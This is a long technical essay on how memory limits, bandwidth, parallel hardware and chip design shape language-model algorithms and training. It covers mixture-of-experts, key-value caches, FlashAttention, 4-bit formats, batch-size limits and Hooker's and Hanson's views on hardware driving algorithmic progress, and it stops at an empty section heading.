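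Gholami and colleagues found that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold while the memory of a single chip only doubled. They also noticed that researchers designed larger models each time memory capacity increased. This is consistent with memory capacity limiting model design, though chipmakers may also have added memory because customers wanted larger models.

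Mixture-of-experts models use extra memory to save computation. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, or 3%, for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter used, so this model needs about 10^11 operations per token, compared with 3.2 × 10^12 for a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

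The server still has to hold every expert, because the next token may need any of them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB and need at least five B200s, whereas 49 billion would take up 25 GB. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the design allows much larger models for a modest increase in training cost but makes inference harder by requiring more memory and more communication between chips.

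### The key-value cache

Language models also need memory for the text they are processing. To write a new token, a model compares it with earlier tokens through attention. For each earlier token, every layer calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. The keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, writing 1,000 tokens after a 100,000-token prompt would require processing about 100 million tokens instead of 101,000.

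The size of a standard cache is

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. DeepSeek's first large model had 67 billion parameters, 95 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, its cache took up 389,120 bytes per token. The model accepted only about 4,000 tokens, so the cache for one text took up at most about 1.6 GB. With 100,000 tokens the cache would have reached 39 GB, and the caches for ten users with texts of that length would have taken up far more memory than the model's weights.

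Designers have greatly shrunk the cache. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) studied PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, running on 64 chips and serving 256 requests at once. When each head had its own keys and values, the cache fit in memory only for texts of up to 512 tokens. Sharing one set among all the heads, and dividing the cache among the chips by request, allowed texts up to 32 times as long.

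*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than that of DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens take up 0.89 GB instead of 389 GB. Several layers share the same entries, which are stored as 4-bit numbers. The 890 bytes exclude a store of the most recent tokens, whose size does not grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek no longer saves most of that store to disk between requests, because recalculating it approximately takes little computation and hardly affects the answers.

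For comparison, the maximum capacity of an HBM stack grew only 16-fold from 2013 to 2026, according to figures in Ma and Patterson. Better algorithms did far more than larger memories to make it practical to process million-token texts.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

When everything fits, whether the processor has to wait for data depends on the program's arithmetic intensity:

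arithmetic intensity = operations performed / bytes moved to or from memory

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a paper from 2008, turned this into a simple model of speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upwards where bandwidth sets the limit, then runs flat at the chip's peak speed. The two parts meet where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. A program needs at least that many operations per byte to use the chip fully.

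The paper compares two processors from the chipmaker AMD. The newer one could do slightly more than four times as much arithmetic but had the same memory bandwidth, so the corner moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that performed one operation per byte gained nothing from the new chip.

The corner is much further out on today's AI chips. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates that the H100's corner is at about 298 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 such operations per second and puts its corner at about 281 operations per byte.

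### Writing text for one user

A language model reads a prompt and writes an answer in very different ways. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, and arithmetic speed is often the limit. But it writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to move all the weights from HBM to its arithmetic units, as *A3C3* (2026) explains. (A mixture-of-experts model needs only the chosen experts.)

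With one user, each 16-bit weight takes two bytes to read and serves for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The intensity is therefore about 1, far below the B200's 281, and bandwidth sets the limit:

maximum tokens per second = bandwidth / bytes read per token

Reading 140 GB of weights at 8 TB per second takes 17.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the chip to about 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds per token, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth would be no faster. If the weights took up a quarter of the space, or 35 GB, the maximum would rise to about 229 tokens per second.

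The chip also has to read the key-value cache. A 39 GB cache, as in the 100,000-token example, would lower the maximum from 57 tokens per second to 45, or from 229 to 108 with the smaller weights. Shrinking only the weights would therefore raise the maximum 2.4-fold instead of fourfold.

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel server processor by comparing GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes all its tokens together. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to read far more from memory.

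When a chip serves several users at once, it can process a batch of B tokens together, reading each weight once and using it B times. This raises the intensity to about B, so a B200 must serve roughly 280 users, each waiting for one token, before arithmetic becomes the limit.

But each user also needs a cache. A B200 holding 140 GB of weights has room for only one 39 GB cache. If the cache took up 890 bytes per token, as in DeepSeek's recent model, the same space would hold caches for about 450 users with 100,000 tokens each. Too little capacity can therefore leave arithmetic units idle by limiting how many users the chip serves at once, even though capacity and bandwidth are separate limits.

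Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that uses 22 of the 512 experts in a layer for each token. If tokens spread evenly, each expert receives about 4% of the batch, so the batch must contain about 6,500 tokens for each expert to receive 280.

Groq and Cerebras chips generate tokens quickly because they keep the weights in the processor's own memory, which avoids the wait for HBM. On-chip memory is small, however, and Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew it, forcing both companies to add external memory later.

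### FlashAttention

An algorithm can also reduce how much data a chip has to move. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, so a text of N tokens produces a table of N² scores. The standard method writes the whole table to HBM, reads it back to convert the scores into proportions, writes the result and reads it again. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do the same calculation without storing the full table in HBM.

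FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. On Nvidia's A100, this memory totals only about 20 MB but is roughly ten times as fast as HBM. Each proportion depends on a sum over a whole row of scores, but the program processes only part of the row at a time. It therefore keeps a running total and rescales its partial result as each new block arrives, which makes the final answer exact. When training needs the scores again, FlashAttention recalculates them instead of reading them from HBM.

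The researchers compared the two methods on an A100, using a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention was 5.7 times as fast as standard attention even though it performed 13% more operations. If algorithmic progress were measured only by counting operations, it would look like a step backwards. Many earlier methods approximated attention with fewer operations but often ran no faster. The speed-up in the table is larger than usual, since *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the typical figure at two to three times.

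FlashAttention also made longer sequences possible, because the extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the sequence length N instead of N². On Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, a Transformer using FlashAttention reached 61.4% accuracy, while earlier Transformers had done no better than chance.

The gain depends on the chip. The amount of data FlashAttention moves is proportional to N²d²/M, where d is the number of values per head and M is the size of the on-chip memory, so doubling M halves the data moved. If HBM were so fast that the processor never had to wait for data, FlashAttention's extra operations would only make attention slower.

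Programmers have therefore had to revise the method for new chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not the speed of on-chip memory or the units that calculate exponentials. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes how FlashAttention-4 uses polynomial approximations to get around the slow exponential units. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further average speedup of 7.3% on a B200, though one of the four kinds of calculation tested became slightly slower.

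### Shorter number formats

Storing each number in fewer bits saves memory capacity and bandwidth on any chip that can unpack the numbers before using them, but it speeds up the arithmetic only on chips with circuits that work on the short numbers directly. *DeepSeek-V4* stores its experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. Current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the format saves only memory. DeepSeek expects that future chips could make the arithmetic a third more efficient.

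Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only zero and the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. The scale factors raise the average to 4.5 bits per number, so 70 billion weights take about 39 GB instead of 35, and the maximum speed in the one-user example is about 203 tokens per second instead of 229.

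Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, but developers could not simply switch formats. When the researchers behind *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) used 4 bits in every linear layer, where most of the computation happens, training failed. They needed four changes to make it stable:

- They kept about 15% of these layers, mostly at the end of the network, in a longer format.
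- They mixed the numbers in each group of 16 in some calculations, so that a single extreme value would not distort the rest.
- They made sure that the rounded weights were the same when the model made predictions and when training calculated corrections.
- They rounded those corrections at random in proportion to distance. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average stays correct.

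They then trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a model trained in 8 bits. But its final loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher, and it averaged 56.7% on coding tests, against 59.5% for the 8-bit model.

Nvidia's early experiments simulated 4-bit arithmetic on 16-bit hardware. This tested accuracy but saved no time. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports training with real 4-bit operations on up to 25 trillion tokens. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the developers switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits and found that loss fell by less than 0.4% on average. The test measured only the effect of switching late, so a model trained in 16 bits from the start might have done better.

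The faster training is therefore neither purely a hardware gain nor purely an algorithmic one.

### How bandwidth fell behind

Computer scientists have worried about memory speed for decades. William Wulf and Sally McKee popularised the term "memory wall" in 1995, when they warned that processors were improving much faster than memory. Gholami and colleagues later compared server hardware over 20 years:

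| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

A program that was balanced between arithmetic and memory at the start would have become about 100 times as fast, not 60,000 times, unless programmers made it move less data.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has not widened in every generation. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit arithmetic became 2.3 times as fast and HBM bandwidth 2.4 times as high, partly because Nvidia used eight HBM stacks instead of five. The gap has grown again with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, but it can read at most four times as many 4-bit weights per second as 16-bit ones. It therefore needs a batch 1.5 times as large with 4-bit numbers to keep its arithmetic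 units busy.

Moving data also takes energy. Accessing external memory uses about 100 times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### The memory shortage of 2026

Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. By contrast, the price per gigabyte of ordinary server memory fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025.

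Prices rose for all kinds of memory in 2026. Average prices rose by 47% for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and by 63% for flash storage in the second quarter, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which covers a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. AI orders and long-term contracts take up about half of the available production capacity. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that some cloud companies have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031.

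IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It does not expect memory supply to ease before the second half of 2028. In February it had expected phone prices to rise only 14% in 2026 and memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 (Lamba, 2026, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*).

These averages overstate how much the price of any particular phone will rise, because cheap models are disappearing from the market. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 12.6% in 2027, but the research firm Counterpoint expects a 6% fall, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

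The shortage can also reduce what new devices can run. Counterpoint found that some manufacturers had cut the memory in their phones. If a new phone has 8 GB instead of 12, it can hold about 7 billion fewer parameters in NVFP4. A language model that ran on the old phone may then not fit on the new one, even if the new processor is faster.

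## Parallelism: which algorithms can use many processors at once

Until the mid-2000s, most programs ran faster on each new processor without changes, because it carried out the same steps at a higher rate. Since then, most of the gains have come from more arithmetic units on each chip and more chips in each data centre. Only programs with many operations that can run at the same time benefit from these.

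### Why chip makers turned to parallel processors

The reason for the change was heat. The power a chip uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

where capacitance measures how much charge the transistors need in order to switch. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when transistors shrink and their voltage falls in proportion. If both fall to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the frequency can rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip runs faster but produces no more heat per square millimetre.

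Around 2005 chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. Without a lower voltage, the same shrinkage and speed-up would have doubled the heat per square millimetre. Intel's desktop processors had reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and clock speeds have not doubled since.

Lowering both voltage and frequency by 20% cuts a processor's power by about half. Two such processors use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work, but a purely serial program runs 20% slower on them. Graphics chips (GPUs) take this tradeoff much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units.

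### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the serial part of a program limits how much extra processors can help. In its modern form, Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / (serial share + parallel share / number of processors)

If 95% of the work is parallel, 1,000 processors run the program only about 20 times as fast as one processor. The parallel part takes almost no time, but the serial 5% takes as long as before.

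John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger problem. If the parallel part grows with the machine while the serial part stays the same length, then

speed-up = serial share + parallel share × number of processors

With a 95% parallel share, the two formulas give very different results:

| Processors | Amdahl, same problem | Gustafson, larger problem |
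|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9× | 9.6× |
| 100 | 16.8× | 95× |
| 1,000 | 19.6× | 950× |

The formulas are consistent, because the 5% means something different in each. Amdahl measures the serial share on one processor, and Gustafson measures it on the parallel machine. A single processor would take 950 times as long to solve Gustafson's larger problem, and the serial part would take 0.005% of that time.

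Gustafson's formula describes AI training better, since developers mostly use extra chips to train larger models on more text, not to finish the same run sooner. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured both cases with a 2-trillion-parameter model on Nvidia GB300 chips. When they tripled both the number of chips, to 12,288, and the amount of text per training step, each chip kept 98.2% of its speed. When they doubled the number of chips to 12,288 without adding text, each kept 91.7%, so total speed rose 1.84-fold.

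Even with a fixed problem, training speeds up much more than Amdahl's law would allow if 95% of the work were parallel. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports 90% of the ideal speed-up between 512 and 8,192 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80% for a model with 70 billion parameters, going from 32 to 4,096 GPUs, so 128 times as many chips made training about 102 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would mean only 0.2% of the work was serial, though much of the loss comes from communication.

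### Why Transformers train in parallel

Before Transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of the text so far, its state:

new state = f(old state, next token)

Suppose an LSTM trains on a text of 1,000 tokens. It combines its initial state with the first token to get a new state, which it uses to predict the second token. It then combines this state with the actual second token to predict the third, and so on. Although the whole text is available from the start, the LSTM cannot process token 500 until it has processed token 499. After the last token, the training algorithm goes through all 1,000 steps in reverse order to compute how to adjust the LSTM's parameters.

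A Transformer has no such running state. Its first layer calculates the keys, values and queries for all 1,000 tokens together. A token's query represents the kind of information relevant to it. Attention then compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A mask hides the later tokens, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. The next layer does the same with the results, for all positions at once. After the last layer, the model has 1,000 predictions to compare with the actual text.

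The number of serial steps a Transformer needs to process a text depends on how many layers it has, not on the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a Transformer with 50 layers needs 50 serial steps, while even a one-layer LSTM needs 1,000.

Transformers suited GPUs, which are most efficient at large matrix multiplications. A Transformer can read a layer's weights once and use them for every token in a 1,000-token text, whereas an LSTM uses its weights again at every step, on much smaller matrices. Training an LSTM on many texts at once helps, but the steps within each text remain serial. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, gave parallel training as one of the architecture's main advantages. Transformers also turned out to need less compute than LSTMs to reach the same loss.

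The Transformer pays for this with the extra arithmetic of attention, and it loses its advantage when it writes, one token at a time.

Researchers have since found ways to train some recurrent networks in parallel too. Mamba, a design from 2023, uses a state update simple enough that a chip can merge two successive updates into one. The chip can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so it gets through 1,000 updates in about 10 rounds. An LSTM's update is too complicated to merge this way.

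Having few serial steps also limits what a model can calculate. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, such as simulating a changing system or planning a series of decisions, need long chains of dependent steps that more parallel computation cannot replace. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of these steps before it produces each token. Writing out its reasoning lets it perform more, because each token becomes an input for the next. Reasoning models therefore bring back some of the serial work that Transformers had removed from training.

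### How developers split a training run

A chip that processes 10,000 tokens per second would need more than three years to train a model on a trillion tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), and recent models train on many trillions.

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program uses this to adjust the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide this work:

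| Method | What each chip handles | What chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | Results passed to the next group |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens sent to their experts and back |

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train a model on many chips. Each chip has a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own texts, and the chips then average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. But the largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers can store a different part of the model on each chip and have the chips fetch the missing parts just before they need them. This saves memory but adds communication.

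Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips. The chips have to combine their results in every layer before any of them can continue, so they need very fast connections.

In a pipeline, the second group of layers cannot start until the first has produced something. Developers therefore cut the batch into small pieces, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. In the simplest schedule, the share of time that chips spend idle is

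idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches)

In a pipeline with 8 stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. Better schedules can in theory remove the idle time, but only if every stage takes equally long. In a test by Fan and colleagues, the last of four stages had 20% more work than average. The first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, whereas a balanced pipeline would have been idle for 4.5%.

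Their own method avoids the pipeline by spreading each layer's parameters over many chips and fetching them shortly before use. It trained the same model 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast, but used 29 to 48% more memory per chip. More memory can therefore help developers make better use of the same parallel processors.

### Communication between chips

Adding chips increases total arithmetic speed, but it also increases the amount of data the chips must exchange. This especially affects mixture-of-experts models, because their chips send every token to its experts and back but do little arithmetic on it. Nvidia explains that small delays in this exchange can add up until the chips can no longer make up for them by calculating while they wait for data, and then adding GPUs does not speed up training.

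Fast connections help only if the program uses them well. The engineers who trained the model on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, found that their program was sending many small messages. Each message had a fixed delay, so the total delay grew large even when there was enough bandwidth. Combining the messages reduced it.

Larger models can be easier to split in one respect. *Agora* (2026), which describes training over the internet, considers a pipeline with a fixed number of stages. If a model becomes twice as wide and twice as deep, each stage does eight times as much arithmetic per token but passes on only twice as much data. This is a calculation and not yet a measured trend, because the developers tested only two model sizes.

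### How large a batch can be

With data parallelism, developers can use more chips by making the batch larger. According to *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), this shortens training only if the extra chips keep the time per step about constant and the larger batch makes each step proportionally more useful.

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, like an opinion poll with few respondents. A larger batch makes it more accurate, but at some point it is accurate enough. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the formula

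progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so twice as many chips produce only a third more progress per step.

Researchers cut the time needed to train BERT, a language model from 2018, from three days to 76 minutes by using many more chips and much larger batches. But when they doubled the batch again, to 16.8 million tokens, training became no faster. *Power Lines* (2025) estimated the critical batch size for that run at 12 million tokens.

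The critical batch size grows during training, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters this way. The method let the model use more parallel hardware and reach a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the number of steps needed at a given batch size changes considerably with the amount of training text but hardly at all with model size, so a bigger model does not by itself allow bigger batches.

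This could become a problem if developers run short of new text and have to train on the same text many times. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a billion tokens. The lowest loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512, probably because the noise in small batches keeps the model from memorising the text. Small batches require many more serial steps, and Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result, however many chips are available for larger batches. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, and splitting each step among more chips would shorten the time somewhat.

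### The shortest possible training step

Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time, because a model's layers have to run in order and each matrix multiplication has a small fixed delay for starting the calculation and exchanging results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate this delay at about 9 microseconds. Their example model has 100 blocks with two multiplications each. A step runs through all the blocks forwards and then backwards, which they count as 400 multiplications in a row, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

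About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process roughly 9 × 10^15 tokens. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^14 parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not allow a larger run of this kind in three months, because the layers and steps must run in sequence and so form the serial part in Amdahl's law.

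Data movement becomes a problem earlier. In simulations with H100s, it started to make chips much less efficient in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year, developers would reach that level a little over two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

These estimates are very uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root instead, as one set of experiments suggested, the threshold for efficient training rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Newer hardware should also raise the threshold, since the simulations connected 8 chips at the highest speed and Nvidia's GB300 systems connect 72. The absolute limit grows with the square of the training time,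 so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

Faster arithmetic does not shorten the fixed delays. Cutting these delays to a tenth would raise the absolute limit a hundredfold, and the researchers doubt that technology similar to today's could do better. To go further, developers would need algorithms that work with larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers.

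Limits on parallelism may matter more once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI suggests that developers could then keep increasing compute by using more chips at once, which would require more parallelism.

### Many attempts and many agents

Parallel chips can also improve the answers of a finished model. Instead of thinking for longer, the model can make several attempts at the same time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

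1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 99.5%. When the attempts run in parallel, the user waits hardly any longer than for one. When memory bandwidth limits the speed, the extra attempts can add little processing time because the chip can process them as a batch.

Real problems differ in difficulty, so the gains are smaller than the formula gives for an average p. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Without such tests, someone has to pick out the right answer. On math problems, the researchers tried choosing the most common answer, but its accuracy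 stopped improving well before the share of problems with at least one correct attempt did.

Voting can still be a better use of tokens than one long chain of thought. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that forcing models to think longer lowered their accuracy. It also found that using the same total number of tokens for several shorter attempts, followed by a vote, raised accuracy by up to about 20%.

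Agents can divide a problem among themselves instead of each attempting all of it. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent, Claude Opus 4, sends several Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search for different things at once. On Anthropic's internal research test, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

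Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of teams, giving each the same token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better. But even a team of better models cannot finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps allows.

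### The hardware lottery

If an algorithm succeeds partly because it suits the available chips, its success does not prove that it was the best idea. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses that term for cases where a research idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's earliest case is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles a century later, when electronics had made them practical.

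Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, but deep networks took about three more decades to gain wide acceptance. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which handled few operations at once and spent too long moving data to and from memory. Companies had little reason to build anything else while general-purpose processors kept improving quickly. Some did build parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but designed them mainly for logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI.

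Graphics processors (GPUs), the hardware that eventually suited neural networks, were originally developed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker argues that specialised AI chips now make it harder for unusual ideas to succeed. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to recognise objects better from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI methods change within months while hardware takes years to change. Chip designers therefore optimise for existing methods, and researchers design new methods for existing chips.

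The strongest objection is that suitability for parallel hardware is a real merit, not luck. Heat would have stopped the rise in clock speeds whatever researchers preferred, so an algorithm that needed ever faster serial processors would have fallen behind on any affordable chip. The economist Robin Hanson likewise expected parallel algorithms to improve faster than serial ones. On this view, Transformers beat LSTMs because they make better use of parallel computation, which physics allows chips to provide cheaply. The neural network case has another explanation, since researchers in the 1990s lacked the large collections of images and text that later networks learned from.

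This objection works well for the broad shift from serial to parallel methods, but less well for choices between parallel methods, because physics does not require chips to favour large, regular matrix multiplications as strongly as GPUs do. Hooker gives the example of removing the individual parameters that matter least in a network. This shrinks networks very effectively, but chips in 2020 mostly could not use the irregular gaps it leaves to calculate faster.

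Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Finding out would mean designing a chip for the idea and then improving the idea for as long as researchers have worked on its rivals. By Hooker's figures, designing a chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years.

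## Cheaper experiments: how hardware helps people find algorithms

The hardware lottery affects which ideas succeed once researchers try them. Hardware also limits how many ideas they can try.

In 2013 Robin Hanson described a puzzle on the blog Overcoming Bias. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a roughly similar rate. But the two come from very different places. Huge companies develop chips in their own research departments, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that watch and copy each other. Hanson thought the coincidence needed an explanation, and quoted estimates like these:

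| Task | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning production | 15 years | 1,000× | 43,000× |
| Solving large, mostly empty systems of equations | 25 years | 10^4× | 10^6× |
| Simulating many bodies that attract each other | 30 years | 10^7× | 10^10× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms improved about one and a half times as fast as hardware in each case. These tasks may not be typical, though, because people looking for examples of better algorithms tend to find tasks where algorithms improved a lot.

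### Why algorithms might keep pace with hardware

Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies may simply improve quickly, but many of them have grown much more slowly than these two. Better programming tools may help the designers of both chips and algorithms, though people in both fields give their tools little of the credit. Better algorithms may make each new generation of chips possible, but that was not what Hanson had heard.

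The fourth explanation seemed to fit best. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Faster computers let them try more ideas, and some of these turn out to be better than the best existing method.

Suppose a group can run 100 trials a year, one idea in 50 works, and each success makes the program 5% more efficient. The group finds two improvements a year, for a total gain of about 10%. With hardware ten times as fast, it can run 1,000 trials and find 20 improvements, which together make the program 2.7 times as efficient. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers try their most promising ideas first and would have to come up with 900 more ideas to test.

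A few days later, Hanson added a second way hardware could drive progress in algorithms. People may already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, like method B in the earlier example with a one-second limit. In that case, faster hardware lets people use an algorithm but doesn't help them discover it.

### Hanson's predictions and the evidence since

Hanson drew two predictions from the idea that hardware is the key to progress in algorithms. The first was that parallel algorithms would improve faster than serial ones. The second was that when progress in parallel hardware eventually slows, as it has for serial hardware, progress in all algorithms will slow by a comparable amount.

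The replacement of LSTMs by Transformers fits the first prediction, but it is weak evidence about experiments, because Transformers would have had an advantage on parallel chips even if experiments had been free. Nobody can test the second prediction yet, because AI chip performance per dollar is still rising quickly.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes a statistical study of language models that detected no change in the rate of algorithmic progress when growth in compute accelerated. If cheaper trials speed up the search for algorithms, that rate should have risen.

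This is weak evidence against a simple version of Hanson's explanation. New ideas may have become harder to find at the same time, which would hide the effect of extra trials. The measurements are also so poor that a moderate acceleration could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI reports that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

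*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. Hardware price-performance has recently grown only 1.49-fold per year, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms have improved almost three times as fast as hardware, rather than at the similar rate Hanson noted. The rates do match if we count all the compute available for experiments, including extra chips that laboratories bought, because this has also roughly tripled each year.

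But the number of staff at the leading laboratories has also grown two- to threefold per year, so more researchers would explain the trend about as well as more experiments would. AI Impacts suggested looking for cases where the hardware used for a task stayed constant for a while and then jumped, but expected such cases to be rare and hard to interpret.

### From small trials to one large run

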